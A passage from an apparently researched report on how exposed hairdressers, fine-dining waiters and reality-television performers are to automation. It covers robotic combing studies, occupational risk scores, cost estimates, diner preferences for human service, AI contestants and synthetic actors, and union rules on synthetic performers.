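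Other teams worked on touch. MIT's RoboWig, also from 2021, detangled hair with a sensor-equipped brush. According to Zhao and colleagues, the detangling robots of that period worked only in constrained settings and from particular starting positions. A later soft robotic hand estimates how hard it is pressing so that it can carry out preset movements safely. *Front Hair Styling Robot System Using Path Planning for Root-Centric Strand Adjustment* (2025) presents a robot that compares front hair with a target style and plans combing strokes from the roots.

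Zhao and colleagues' own system, DYMO-Hair, comes from Carnegie Mellon University and several partners. It works in a loop:

1. A camera on the robot's arm photographs the hair from several angles, and software turns the images into the grid.
2. The user shows the robot a target hairstyle or describes one in words.
3. The software samples possible strokes and uses a learned model to predict how each would move the hair.
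4. The robot makes the most promising strokes, looks again and plans the next ones.

The researchers trained the model entirely on simulated hair, including about 10,000 combing movements on ten hairstyles. They tested it in simulation on seven styles not used in training. On average, it finished with 22 per cent less error than an earlier robot that followed hand-written rules, and its success rate was 42 percentage points higher. The standard for success was lenient, requiring the robot to remove only a tenth or three-tenths of the original error, depending on how messy the hair was at the start.

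When the instructions were in words, such as a request to make the hair neat and tidy, Google's image generator drew several possible results and a language model chose one. The 58 people in the user study rated how well the chosen pictures matched the request, giving an average of 5.69 out of 7. This is modest evidence that software can handle part of a consultation, though the pictures showed only styles that combing could achieve.

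The same study tested whether a language model that can process images could also direct the combing. In two versions of the system, Google's Gemini chose each stroke, and participants scored the final hairstyles 1.3 to 1.6 points lower than those of DYMO-Hair. In the tests on real wigs, Gemini generally interpreted the request correctly but could not reliably predict what a stroke would do. General-purpose AI may therefore help with discussing a haircut sooner than with cutting hair.

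The real-world tests used seven wigs on a stationary mannequin head. The wigs were short, medium or long, and straight or wavy, and none had tightly coiled hair. The robot combed with a thin rod and had no scissors. Some strokes failed because hair fell unexpectedly or caught around the ear, but the robot usually got closer to the target after further attempts. It did this without any training on real hair, which is impressive for combing research but still far from salon work.

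In 2020 the American engineer Shane Wighton posted a video of a home-built machine that cut his hair with scissors. The video shows that a machine can cut hair, but not how often it would do so correctly on other people.

### Why barbers and hairdressers got different scores

Frey and Osborne gave hairdressers an 11 per cent probability of computerisation in 2013. The figure usually quoted for barbers is 80 per cent. Barbers are not among the 220 occupations with the lowest probabilities, so their score is at least 24 per cent. Theatrical make-up artists, who also do manual work on people's heads, scored 1 per cent.

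The work differs much less than that. Barbers and hairdressers both shampoo, cut and style hair, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Barbers, Hairstylists, and Cosmetologists*. Barbers serve mostly men and do more shaving, while hairdressers do more colouring and chemical treatment. Many states let training for one licence count towards the other, and a few combine the two.

Part of the gap arises because Frey and Osborne labelled 70 occupations by hand to build their model, and they labelled hairdressers "not computerisable". That label would have lowered the hairdressers' score but did not guarantee a low one, since the American Action Forum critique showed that restaurant servers had the same label and still scored 94 per cent. The rest of the gap must come from the nine O*NET ratings, which included originality and knowledge of the fine arts. Make-up artists and hairdressers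 probably rated higher on these two than barbers did, since they design looks for each client.

Small differences in the ratings can produce a large difference in probability when an occupation is near the classifier's dividing line. Dexterity protects both trades from automation, so it should have kept their probabilities close together.

Collab365's task-based scores do keep barbers and hairdressers close, at 18 and 15 out of 100, with overlapping plausible ranges. These scores are lightly documented and cover only AI, while the 2013 model covered all computer-controlled equipment, so the two can be compared only on how consistently they rate similar jobs. Pew Research Center (2023) also used barbers as an example of a job with low exposure to AI. Anyone using the 2013 scores should consider whether a gap between two similar occupations comes from the method before concluding that the jobs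 differ.

### What a robot haircut would cost

The median hairdresser in the United States earned $17.21 an hour in May 2025, including tips. At two haircuts an hour, labour costs about $8.60 per haircut. This figure leaves out self-employed hairdressers and the employer's other costs, so it slightly underestimates what a salon would save by using a machine.

Minevich found that estimates of the hourly cost of general-purpose robots range from $2 to more than $35. At $2, which excludes the price of the machine, a robot could take eight times as long as a hairdresser and still be cheaper, but at $35 it would have to be twice as fast.

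Agility expects its next warehouse robot to cost $80,000 a year over its lifetime. A robot at that price would need to do about 9,300 haircuts a year to match $8.60 each. In a salon open 2,500 hours a year, that means one every 16 minutes throughout opening hours, but salons are busiest in the evenings and at weekends. A simpler machine might cost much less. At a hypothetical $15,000 a year, it would break even at about seven haircuts a day over 250 days.

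Under the cost rule, the machine's cost also includes supervision and injuries. If a member of staff on the median wage watched four machines, each doing two haircuts an hour, supervision would add about $2.15 to each cut. If the machine seriously injured one client in 5,000, at a cost of $20,000 per injury, that would add another $4. Together these costs would take up about $6.15 of the $8.60 before the salon had paid for the robot.

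The possible saving from automation is also small compared with the price. If a salon charges $30 for a haircut, labour is $8.60 of that, and the rest covers costs such as rent, products and time when the chair is empty. Even a free and perfect machine could cut the price only to about $21. Rising wages will slowly increase the saving, because haircuts tend to become more expensive relative to machine-made goods.

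### Clients and licences

The saving is small, so a mild preference for a person would be enough to keep the hairdresser. If a machine did the haircut for $4, a client would need to value the hairdresser at only $4.60 extra, or about 15 per cent of a $30 price. Nobody seems to have measured this premium for haircuts, so it is unclear whether clients would pay it.

There are reasons to think many clients value a hairdresser's company. O*NET ranks building and maintaining relationships second among hairdressers' work activities, behind dealing with the public. Pugh interviewed hairdressers, among other workers, about being seen and understood. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says hairdressers need to be friendly to build and keep a clientele, which suggests that clients who dislike the company go elsewhere.

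A familiar stylist also knows what went wrong last time. Software could gain some of that knowledge from the records salons already keep of colours, treatments and clipper settings. It would have more trouble replacing the trust clients place in someone holding scissors next to their eyes. Some clients would prefer a machine because it would not make small talk.

Every US state requires hairdressers and barbers to hold a licence. Candidates normally have to graduate from an approved programme and pass a written exam, and some states also test practical skills. These rules make the trade more expensive to enter. A salon that wanted to serve clients with a machine would probably have to employ a licensed person to supervise it or persuade the state to change the rules.

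Licensing protects hairdressers from automation less than it protects doctors. Utah has already shown that a state can suspend professional licensing rules for a trial, and a bad haircut does less harm than a wrong prescription. Licensing also doesn't stop people from cutting their own hair, so a company could sell a home haircutting machine without following salon rules, though it would still be liable for injuries.

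### Jobs and the official projection

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment in the trade to grow by 7 per cent between 2025 and 2035, compared with 3 per cent for all occupations:

| | Barbers | Hairdressers, hairstylists and cosmetologists |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs in 2025 | 75,800 | 595,000 |
| Projected jobs in 2035 | 78,300 | 640,900 |
| Growth | 3% | 8% |
| Self-employed | 80% | 48% |
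| Median hourly pay, May 2025 | $18.37 | $17.21 |

The bureau's previous projection, for 2024 to 2034, was that the number of hairdressers would grow by only 5 to 6 per cent. It attributes the growth to steady demand for basic hair care and rising demand for colouring, straightening and other advanced treatments. It mentions competition from nail and skin specialists but not from machines.

About 80,300 hairdressing jobs will open up each year, but only around 4,800 of them will come from growth. The rest will replace people who retire or change occupation. Hairdressers earn less than the median for all American workers, which is $24.51 an hour. Their low pay protects their jobs because it makes it harder for a robot to do the work for less.

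### Which haircuts would go first

Short clipper cuts at a single length are the easiest haircuts to automate. The clipper's plastic guard rests on the scalp and moves with the head, so it sets the length and keeps the blade off the skin. The machine doesn't need to track individual strands, and a single number specifies the style. A mistake is usually a missed patch, which a second pass will fix. Many people already do these cuts at home with clippers that often cost no more than a few visits to a barber.

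A fade, which blends several lengths around the sides of the head, would be harder for a robot. Layered cuts on long hair would be automated much later, because the robot has to lift sections, hold them at an angle and judge how they will fall. Colouring also involves chemicals that react at different speeds on different hair and are used close to the eyes and skin.

Under the cost rule, the easiest cuts are less attractive to automate because they are also the quickest for a person. A barber on the median wage who does three clipper cuts an hour costs about $6.10 per cut, so a machine would save less on each one than on a long colour appointment.

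Barbershop owners also have little reason to buy a haircutting machine, since four-fifths of barbers work for themselves and would be paying to replace their own labour. Automation is more likely to start with self-service booths in supermarkets or railway stations, because the company running them would have no barbers to displace and could design the service around the machine. The history of bank tellers suggests that this kind of competitor would threaten barbers' jobs more than machines in barbershops would.

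The effect on jobs would still be limited at first. Barbers hold about 11 per cent of jobs in the trade, and many of their clients want more than a single-length cut. The colouring and chemical treatments that the bureau expects to drive growth are among the tasks furthest from automation.

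## Fine-dining service

Since 2013, diners at some American restaurants have been able to order and pay without speaking to a waiter. The country still has about 2.3 million jobs for waiters, and expensive restaurants tend to employ the most staff per guest.

### A waiter's tasks

O*NET's *Waiters and Waitresses* lists 27 tasks. Collecting payment and checking the age of people who order alcohol have the highest importance, at 97 out of 100. Taking orders scores 94 and serving the food 90. The table groups the tasks and adds timing the courses, which O*NET doesn't list, and its verdicts are judgements.

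| Part of the job | What machines can already do | What is left for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting and seating | Take bookings | Welcoming guests and recognising regulars |
| Advising on food and wine | Describe dishes and suggest wines on a screen | Judging a guest's mood and budget |
| Taking orders | All of it, by tablet or phone | Talking to guests who prefer to |
| Carrying food and drinks | Bring trays to the table | Setting plates and full glasses in front of guests |
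| Timing the courses | Show the kitchen how long a table has waited | Noticing that guests are not ready for the next course |
| Handling complaints | Record them and adjust the bill | Apologising and working out what would help |
| Taking payment | All of it, by tablet or phone | Helping when something goes wrong |
| Clearing, cleaning and laying tables | Carry away dishes that a person has loaded | Nearly everything else |

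Telephone ordering is one of the easier parts of restaurant service to automate, because callers mostly want the same few things. According to the newsletter writer Ancill, the seafood chain Red Lobster uses an AI phone agent in all its restaurants to answer every call and take routine takeaway orders.

Robots are better at carrying food than at clearing tables because carrying is mostly navigation. Epoch AI found that companies already use robots commercially for navigation, including food delivery in several cities, but not for most household and industrial tasks. PYMNTS's *From Kitchen to Front of House, Restaurants Deploy AI-Powered Robots* describes robots with several trays that steer around obstacles in American dining rooms and work alongside human staff.

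Robots that do a server's whole job are still at the research stage. In *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026), researchers had a robot take orders, serve food and clean tables. They tested whether people would mind correcting it with simple button presses, since diners change their orders and make unexpected requests.

### Tablets on the table

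In 2007, the restaurant entrepreneur Jack Baum asked his business students at Southern Methodist University how diners could pay without waiting for the bill. He and three of the students turned the best answer into a company, Ziosk, whose tablet lets diners order, pay and play games at the table. The tablet appeared in 125 branches of Chili's in 2013 and is now in thousands of restaurants. Other restaurants let customers order from their own phones.

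Adam Ozimek argues in an essay for EIG that tablets could, in theory, have fully automated the waiter's job more than a decade ago, and that waiters remain because diners value them. His main example is Olive Garden, an Italian-style chain, where diners can order and pay by tablet but a waiter still greets them, offers to take the order and checks on them during the meal. He describes a single visit in 2025, so the essay does not show how many waiters each branch employs.

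The essay overstates what a tablet can do, because somebody still has to bring the food and clear the table. Suppose four waiters look after three tables each and spend a quarter of their time on orders and payment. If tablets took over all of that work, the restaurant would still need three waiters, each looking after four tables.

Diners may also want some human contact when a machine interacts with them. Wu, Fan and colleagues, in *Tech-touch balance in the service encounter*, found in two studies that adding human service to a mostly robotic service made customers value the experience more and want to come back. This happened only when the robot's tasks involved interacting with customers. This suggests that a restaurant gains more from keeping a waiter alongside a robot that takes orders than alongside one that only carries trays.

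Tipping weakens US restaurants' incentive to automate. If a waiter earns $17 an hour and $10 of that comes from tips, replacing the waiter saves the restaurant only $7 an hour. Diners save the other $10 unless the restaurant raises its prices.

### The 94 per cent score

In 2013, Frey and Osborne labelled waiters "not computerisable" by hand, meaning only that machines could not do all of the job's tasks. Their classifier nevertheless gave waiters a 94 per cent probability of computerisation.

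The scores for other restaurant jobs make the 94 per cent for waiters look doubtful. Hosts scored 97 per cent and the staff who clear tables 91, but bartenders and dishwashers scored only 77. Frey and Osborne used dishwashing as an example of work that is easier to automate because it needs little social intelligence. Waiters need more social intelligence than dishwashers, yet their score is 17 points higher.

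Frey and Osborne thought high-scoring occupations could be automated within "perhaps a decade or two", which would mean by about 2033. They did not forecast how many jobs would disappear, since that also depends on wages, laws and public acceptance. But they described the probabilities as a rough timeline, and 13 years later there is little sign of automation in the number of waiters.

Data USA's *Waiters & waitresses* gives a total of 1,850,112 waiters and waitresses in 2024, slightly below the historical peak, based on a survey of households. The government's survey of employers found 2.3 million jobs that year. According to EIG's essay, the employer figure is higher partly because it counts people twice if they wait tables at two restaurants.

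The Bureau of Labor Statistics' newest projection, in *Waiters and Waitresses*, is for jobs to grow by 2 per cent, from 2,284,400 in 2025 to 2,330,900 in 2035, compared with 3 per cent for all occupations. The previous projection was a fall of about 1 per cent. The bureau expects self-service ordering and takeaway meals to reduce the need for waiters, so the main threat is people eating more meals without table service.

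*Technology at work*, a later set of slides by Osborne, gives a very different forecast from the 2013 score. A new model of British employment gave waiters a 78 per cent probability of higher employment, the ninth highest of all occupations. According to one slide, waiters are "the human face of the business" and allow it to charge more. Experts had labelled waiters at a workshop before the model scored them, so the forecast partly reflects the experts' opinion. The new model forecast demand rather than what machines could do, as the 2013 model had, and it has been the better guide for waiters so far.

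### One code for every waiter

These figures are not specific to fine dining, because O*NET puts banquet servers, cocktail servers, room-service staff and the people who clear tables under the same code as waiters in luxury restaurants. Its survey answers vary accordingly. Fifty-three per cent of respondents said dealing with the public was extremely important in their job, and 24 per cent said it was not important at all. Twenty-nine per cent said their job was completely automated, and 38 per cent said it was not automated at all.

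Wine service is an example of fine-dining work that the average obscures. O*NET lists recommending wines and pouring them at the table as only "supplemental" tasks. Both score 69 out of 100 for importance, which is high enough for a core task, so they must be supplemental because too few respondents do them.

Pay gives a rough upper limit on the number of fine-dining waiter jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that experienced waiters may move into fine dining for higher tips, and the best-paid tenth of waiters, about 228,000 jobs, earn more than $31.12 an hour. That tenth probably includes many people in busy bars and steakhouses. For a lower limit, if 300 restaurants of the kind that win Michelin stars employ 20 waiters each, they account for 6,000 jobs, or about 0.3 per cent of all waiter jobs.

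A reasonable guess between these limits is 3 per cent, or nearly 70,000 jobs. At that share, a survey of 45 waiters would include one or two from fine dining. Even if the true risk of automation were 10 per cent for fine-dining waiters and 94 per cent for other waiters, the average would still be about 91 per cent. A score for the whole occupation therefore cannot show whether fine-dining waiters are safe from automation.

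### Selling attention

Expensive restaurants are less likely to use tablets or phone ordering, according to EIG's essay, and often add staff instead. Different people may pull out the chairs, clean the table between courses, push the cheese trolley and advise on wine. Ozimek once visited a restaurant with the top rating from the American Automobile Association where two men did nothing but open the front door and greet customers by name. Automatic doors have existed for decades, so a lack of technology does not explain why the restaurant employed them.

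Luxury restaurants automate the dining room least, even though they could save far more per guest by using machines. A waiter who earns the median wage of $16.94 an hour and looks after 16 diners costs each of them about $1.06 for a one-hour meal. If a luxury waiter earns $31.12 an hour and looks after four guests through a three-hour dinner, the cost is about $23 per guest.

They have good reason not to if guests would pay at least $23 less for the same food without the waiter. What they sell includes:

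- **Attention.** A waiter with only four guests can notice an empty glass before anyone asks. Giving the same waiter 16 guests would cut the cost by taking away what they paid for.
- **Rank.** Being served by somebody can make a guest feel important, which makes the service partly a status good.
- **Ceremony.** Carving at the table is slower than carving in the kitchen, but guests can watch it.

Work that guests do not see is more exposed to automation. A luxury restaurant loses nothing by sending orders to the kitchen electronically or letting software do the accounts. The people who carry plates from the kitchen to a side table are also more exposed than the waiter who presents the dish.

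### Robots in luxury settings

The most direct evidence on social rank comes from Ma, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Robot Disadvantage in Luxury Services*. They analysed reviews from a travel website and ran a field study at a hotel and three randomised experiments. Customers' preference for robots over people was weaker in luxury services than in mainstream ones. Their desire for staff to treat them as superior accounted for the difference, since they feel less superior when a robot serves them than when a person does.

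Ma and colleagues also found that a luxury firm could reduce the disadvantage by presenting itself as committed to social equality or by making robot service a mark of high status. A restaurant could therefore make a rare and costly robot part of the ceremony, though this might work only until ordinary restaurants had such robots too.

In *Human Versus Robot*, a field experiment in the Netherlands, 200 hotel guests got information from either a person or a robot. The researchers found no difference between the two groups in satisfaction, sense of hospitality or intention to return. Hotelschool The Hague, which ran two of the hotels, says that a five-star hotel in Amsterdam also took part. Guests could choose whom to ask, so people who disliked robots could avoid them. If the groups were of equal size, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more.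 Giving directions also involves less hospitality than serving a long dinner.

A business's image also affects how customers respond to robots. UNSW BusinessThink's *Are service robots suitable for all brands?* describes an experiment in which people imagined a hotel chain using robots for check-in and restaurant service. Their willingness to book averaged 5.11 out of 7 for a brand with a sincere personality and 5.61 for a futuristic one. The gap is modest, but it suggests that robots would be less appealing in a restaurant that sells old-fashioned warmth.

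### Where robots are common

Restaurants in China, Japan and South Korea have been among the heaviest users of serving robots. These are typically chains and mid-priced restaurants, where a robot brings the trays and people do the rest of the waiter's job. The robots' success there is therefore weak evidence about whether diners would accept one for a tasting menu.

MARKETECH APAC reported that Heweilai, a restaurant in China, stopped using its robots because they kept bumping into one another in its small dining room. Fine-dining rooms often have more space between tables, so crowding may be less of a problem there.

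China Daily (2025) reported that mid- to high-end hotels in southern China actively use intelligent equipment, while luxury hotels there make relatively little use of robots. An interviewee explained that guests of classic and upscale hotels tend to be middle-aged or older and prefer human contact. If so, the preference depends more on guests' age than on a wish to feel superior, and it might weaken as younger guests replace them.

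Chhatwal's *Where Will Your Customers Let You Replace a Human?* cites the International Federation of Robotics for sales of more than 42,000 hospitality robots worldwide in 2024. Most of those were built to guide customers, give information or let staff help from a distance, so the figure is a poor measure of how many robots wait on tables.

### Price cuts, novelty and younger diners

In *Willingness-to-pay for robot-delivered tourism and hospitality services*, Ivanov and Webster (2021) surveyed 1,573 people from 99 countries, who on average expected to pay less for service by a robot than by a person. One group would pay nearly the same for either, while the other expected deep discounts. If a luxury restaurant passed on the whole $23 saving from a $250 dinner, the price would fall by 9 per cent, which might satisfy the first group but probably not the second.

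The people least willing to pay for robot service were older and better educated and travelled more often, which seems to describe many luxury restaurant customers. But the prices were hypothetical, and nobody seems to have tested real prices in an expensive restaurant, where guests have already chosen to pay for service.

Novelty could strengthen or weaken the preference, since diners may try a robot once for fun, or find it strange at first and then get used to it. Li and colleagues found that customers at Chinese universities who had chosen a robot for their previous parcel were 24.6 percentage points more likely to choose one again, which suggests that some customers keep using robots after the novelty wears off.

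Hotel reviews also show little reaction to robots. A student poster by Shea compared 48 hotels that used robots with 48 similar hotels that did not, using nearly 100,000 reviews from 2020 to 2023. The average scores differed by only 0.022. Shea suggests that the novelty may have worn off, but the study did not track hotels from before they had robots. The pandemic may also have raised the scores of hotels with robots, since research from the period found that customers welcomed robots partly because they reduced contact with other people.

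Evidence on younger diners is mixed. Ivanov and Webster found that younger people would pay more for robot service. Wang and Papastathopoulos (2023), in *Cross-segment validation of customer support for AI-based service robots*, asked people to imagine robots at four kinds of restaurant:

| Restaurant | Participants |
|---|---|
| Luxury | 428 |
| Fine dining | 420 |
| Casual | 409 |
| Quick service | 410 |

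In all four, people who trusted technology more were more willing to accept robots and support their use. The link between trusting technology and expecting the robots to perform well did not differ between generations. Young and old could still differ in how keen they were, because a link can be equally strong in two groups even if one trusts technology much more. For the same reason, the study does not show that luxury diners accept robots as readily as fast-food customers.

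Hong Kong Baptist University's *Table for One, Please* describes research in airports, restaurants and hotels in which lone customers formed stronger bonds with service robots than groups did, but were also more sensitive to the robots' unnatural qualities. A couple at an anniversary dinner might hardly notice a robot's oddness, but they would have less use for its company.

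## Reality television performance

A reality show offers little apart from the people in it, while a waiter brings food as well as company. On a dating programme, someone who proposes might really be rejected in front of a few million viewers and has to live with the answer after filming ends, whereas nobody takes that risk in a scene generated by software.

Replacing reality television contestants with a program that copied their every word and gesture would turn the show into a drama, whereas a machine that cut hair perfectly would still supply a haircut. An artificial cast could still find an audience, since plenty of people watch dramas. The difference between reality television and drama is one of degree, because producers choose the cast, arrange the situations and edit the footage, and most viewers know this.

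The cost rule protects these performers unusually well because so many viewers share the cost of each one. Suppose a series pays 30 people $1,000 a week for four weeks and two million people watch it. The cast costs $120,000, so each viewer has to value having real people on screen at only 6 cents, whereas a luxury diner has to value the waiter at about $23. But an artificial show also does without locations, cameras and most of the crew. If those cost another $6 million, each viewer has to value the real show at just over $3.

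### A missing occupation

O*NET has no separate entry for reality television performers. They probably belong in *Entertainers and Performers, Sports and Related Workers, All Other*, which covers workers the other codes leave out, though its description does not name them. O*NET collects no data on such categories, so there are no task lists or ratings from which to calculate a score.

A researcher who wants a score for reality television performers has to use one from related occupations. One option is the score for actors, though much of their work is learning and rehearsing a script. Another is the average for the whole arts, sport and media family, which Sartor and colleagues put slightly above average for software exposure and below average for robots. However, that family also includes film editors, whom software threatens far more than the people on screen.

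Employer surveys probably miss many reality performers too, because producers usually sign them up as "participants" and not as employees.

Without an official task list, the one below is a judgement about what the work involves.

| Task | What software can produce | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Getting cast | An applicant's photographs and life story | A past that friends and former partners can confirm |
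| Living on camera for weeks | Footage of somebody in a house | Somebody who gets tired, loses their temper or walks out |
| Conflict and disclosure | A quarrel or a confession | A friendship to lose or a secret to keep |
| Interviews to camera | Fluent answers in character | Memories of what happened |
| Promotion and sponsorship | Any number of adverts and posts | Public appearances; somebody who has used the product |

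Of these tasks, sponsorship is the most exposed to automation, since an advertiser may only need an attractive face holding the product. This exposure matters because sponsors can keep paying a contestant long after the programme stops doing so.

### One-sided bonds

Sponsors pay former contestants because viewers feel they know them. In 1956, Donald Horton and Richard Wohl called this kind of one-sided bond "para-social". Reality television encourages it with frequent episodes and interviews in which people confide in the camera.

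Audiences can form bonds with people who aren't real. They grieve when a soap opera kills off a favourite character, although they know that the actor is fine, so an artificial character could attract the same feeling. It is less clear whether the bond would be as strong with a character that is presented as a real person, once viewers know that it was invented.

Evidence about chatbots does not settle whether viewers would bond with AI performers, because a chatbot replies to its user and a television performer doesn't. The Straits Times' *Singing, dancing and getting dumped by AI on South Korean TV* (2026) reports that at least one in five Americans has had romantic interactions with a chatbot, and some users of therapy chatbots also feel a bond with them.

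The same article describes *My AI Partner: Strange Love*, a six-episode South Korean series in which three celebrities dated AI avatars that appeared on a tablet. A technology company designed the avatars after surveying the celebrities about their ideal partners. One avatar cut short a fishing trip, saying the pair had nothing to talk about. Another kept singing at karaoke until its screen went blank, and its date, the cartoonist Kian84, admitted he pitied it.

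The celebrities started dressing up for their dates and felt nervous before them. By the end, Kian84 placed his avatar somewhere between a human and a machine, while the comedian Jang Do-yeon ruled out continuing because she wanted something human-like. The series ended in September 2026 with modest ratings success. It shows that people can grow attached to an avatar on camera, though three entertainers making a programme are hardly typical. The audience was still watching human beings who risked losing their dignity.

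The members of the South Korean boy band Plave appear only as animated characters, and they have performed as far away as Singapore. Real singers supply the voices and movements, so the band's success is evidence that fans don't need to see a human face, but it doesn't show that they would accept a performance with no person behind it.

### Artificial casts so far

Contestants on Netflix's *The Circle* live in separate flats, communicate only through an app and rate one another's popularity, so an artificial contestant can take part without a body. The producers entered a chatbot called Max in the sixth season, in 2024. According to Netflix, they interviewed it as they would a human applicant, rehearsed the game with stand-ins, and told it to aim for popularity rather than winning. The chatbot created the character of a 26-year-old veterinary intern with a dog, and the stand-up comedian Griffin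 James appeared in the photographs.

Max's main weakness was its language, which was often flat or too formal, and the producers had to keep reminding the software that the character was young. It still fooled people. Sportskeeda's *The Circle season 6 episodes 5* reports that one player set out to remove the bot but accused a human contestant, after which Max withdrew from the game.

The AI player Max was an early success at imitating human conversation by text, and later models have been more persuasive than professional canvassers in text conversations. The experiment provides little evidence about audiences, because Netflix gives no viewing figures for Max and the other players were human. The showrunner, Susan House, did not present it as a step towards replacing people.

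The largest audience so far was for *Fruit Love Island*, an AI-generated parody of the dating series *Love Island* with a cast of humanoid fruit, which appeared on TikTok on 13 March 2026. Its 22 short episodes drew more than 300 million views, according to C21Media's *Fruit Love Island takes social media by storm*. The most popular episode drew 39 million views in two weeks, according to The Star's *AI-generated Fruit Love Island takes TikTok by storm* (2026).

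Viewers voted on the couples and suggested plots, which a programme with real contestants can only partly allow. DesignRush's *TikTok Series 'Fruit Love Island' Reveals AI Risk After 300M Views* reports that the creator stopped on 28 March, citing hate and a lack of revenue, and that 12 episodes disappeared from the platform. The series also borrowed its format and much of its humour from a programme with a human cast.

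TMTPost's *水果AI、海马孕夫、蟑螂人......猎奇AI剧，为何霸榜海外？*, a Chinese article from July 2026, reports that AI shows held the top three places on TikTok's short-drama chart on 29 June. Their plots involved an unfaithful mango, a vengeful pregnant seahorse and a betrayed cockroach, and none had a human character. Viewers may accept artificial characters more easily when they aren't presented as people.

Artificial performers that do look human have had a harder time. Eline Van der Velden's studio, Particle 6, launched a synthetic actress called Tilly Norwood in 2025, and Hollywood reacted angrily. Van der Velden told critics that the character was "experimentation, not substitution", according to Fortune (2025). By July 2026, Norwood had not appeared in a film, but the studio had just announced that she would star in *Misaligned*, a feature made almost entirely with AI. Oman Observer's *AI actress Tilly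 Norwood to star in feature film* (2026) reports that human writers, technicians and actors would also work on the film.

Northeastern Global News quotes a statement from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA objecting that Norwood has "no life experience to draw from". That objection applies even more strongly to reality television, because the performer's own life is the story. An actor draws on life experience to play somebody else, and a good enough imitation might satisfy an audience that came for the story.

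Synthetic influencers, who post on social media as if they were real people, are the closest competitors to former contestants. Bored Panda's *Fake Faces, Real Followers* says that fictional people are gaining genuine followers, but that many users assume they are real. Followers who have been fooled have not chosen a machine over a person, so follower counts overstate how far people accept artificial influencers.

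### Who the rules protect

SAG-AFTRA's contracts now restrict synthetic performers, but many reality contestants work outside those contracts. The union says it represents reality performers and can cover them under its Network Code, the agreement for non-dramatic television, "depending on the structure of the production". The 2014–2018 version of the code covers singers, comedians, quiz masters and others who "perform as talent". It excludes audience participants and does not mention reality casts.

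Whether a reality television participant counts as a performer seems to depend on the show's format. Los Angeles Business Journal reported in 2005 that contestants on *American Idol*, who sing, counted as performers, while the union responsible at the time was recruiting hosts and narrators but not ordinary participants. mxdwn says that the 2025 code covers performers on reality programmes, but this leaves open whether a participant on a show about people living in a villa is a performer.

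The answer determines whether the rules on synthetic performers apply. According to SAG-AFTRA (2024), the Network Code defines a synthetic performer as a digital creation that looks like a real performer but not an identifiable one, has no human voice behind it, and fills a role for which the producer has hired nobody. Max would probably not have qualified because he had a comedian's face.

A producer who uses a synthetic performer must notify the union and bargain over payment only if the performer replaces someone the contract would have covered, so replacing a contestant who was never under the contract requires neither. The code also exempts non-human characters, so a broadcaster could make its own *Fruit Love Island* without notifying anyone.

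The union won stronger terms in its 2026 contract with film and television studios (TheWrap, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*). Studios agreed not to use a synthetic performer in a role that a union member could play unless it adds "significant additional value". TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* explains that the contract does not define this phrase. If bargaining fails, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than a human performer would have earned. The union's chief negotiator expects the process to take about a month and hopes the delay and uncertainty will deter producers.

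The studios had rejected a simpler rule, nicknamed the "Tilly tax", that would have made them pay the union what a human would have cost. The new terms should still reach non-dramatic television, because the 2025 Network Code commits its producers to adopting them (Lewis, 2025, *SAG-AFTRA National Board Overwhelmingly Approves Network Television Code Deal With Producers*).

Advertising has separate rules, which matter to contestants who live on sponsorship. When a commercial uses only synthetic performers, the producer and the union must negotiate over what, if anything, the producer pays into the performers' pension and health plans (DLA Piper, 2025). New York passed a law in December 2025 that requires advertisers to disclose synthetic performers, but it does not apply to the programmes. The European Union's AI Act requires professional users of deepfakes to disclose them, with a lighter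 duty for plainly fictional works. Disclosure helps real performers only if viewers care, and buyers in the computer-game experiment did not.

American contestants are also in a dispute over whether they are employees. Michigan Public (2024) reported that the National Labor Relations Board had accused the producers of *Love Is Blind*, a Netflix dating show, of misclassifying its cast as participants. If the cast members are employees, they can form a union and bargain over pay and hours.

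An earlier lawsuit by a former contestant, Jeremy Hartwell, alleged days of up to 20 hours for $1,000 a week. His lawyers estimated that this came to about $7 an hour, when California's minimum wage was $16, according to the law firm Faruqi & Faruqi. The case settled for $1.4 million, and the production company still denies wrongdoing (Soen, 2026, *Love Is Blind cast and crew members sued the show*).

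Higher pay would barely change the incentive to automate. At $16 an hour, each cast member would cost $2,240 for a 140-hour week before overtime, raising the cost of the hypothetical 30-person cast from 6 cents a viewer to about 13.

### Loggers, story producers and editors

Viewers may insist on a real cast, but they never see the staff who turn the footage into episodes. Loggers watch the recordings and note what happens and when. Story producers look for plots in those notes, and editors assemble the scenes. Most of this work is searching, summarising and arranging recorded material, which AI can increasingly do.

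Ten cameras recording 16 hours a day for 30 days would produce 4,800 hours of footage, which would take one person 120 forty-hour weeks to watch at normal speed. Software can transcribe the speech and index every quarrel in a small fraction of that time. Deciding which quarrel matters is harder to automate, and so is persuading a contestant to talk about it, which producers on set often do. PYMNTS's *An AI With No Body Just Landed a Movie Deal* reports that Hollywood already uses AI in editing and script analysis, and that Netflix has bought an AI film-making company founded by Ben Affleck.

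These workers also have few formal protections. JIPEL, a New York University law journal, traces the growth of reality television partly to the 2007–2008 writers' strike, when networks needed programmes that used fewer union members. It reports that some producers work 90 to 100 hours for a flat weekly fee. Because the fee is flat, software that halves those hours would probably save the company money only by letting it hire fewer people.

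Cheaper production could also lead to more programmes, and therefore more work for contestants, even as each programme employs fewer editors.

### Few jobs, and limited viewing time

Very few people make a living as reality performers. Transfer Virginia's *Entertainers and Performers, Sports and Related Workers, All Other* lists about 30,000 jobs, apparently nationwide, in the catch-all category that includes them. That is roughly one American job in 5,000, and reality performers hold only some of those jobs. Many contestants appear once and return to their previous work.

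Income probably goes mostly to a few stars, because viewers can follow only so many people and one famous contestant can advertise to millions with little extra effort. Digital replicas could widen the gap. The Network Code requires a covered performer's consent before a producer uses a replica in a new programme, but a star who agreed could appear in several places at once and take work from lesser-known people. Would-be contestants are also plentiful. In 2005, the media scholar John Caldwell described on-screen and off-screen talent as a buyer's market.

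Even viewers who prefer real people may spend less time watching them. If each of *Fruit Love Island*'s 300 million views had lasted two minutes, the total would be 10 million hours, as much as a million people watching a ten-hour series. The true figure is probably much lower, since TikTok counts views that last only a moment. But one person made the series, and it was free to watch. Trammell expects human entertainers to lose viewers' time to such machine-made alternatives.

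Broadcasters that lose viewing hours will order fewer series. Established stars could keep their existing followers, so unknown applicants would lose out first.

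## Whether the scores predict jobs and pay

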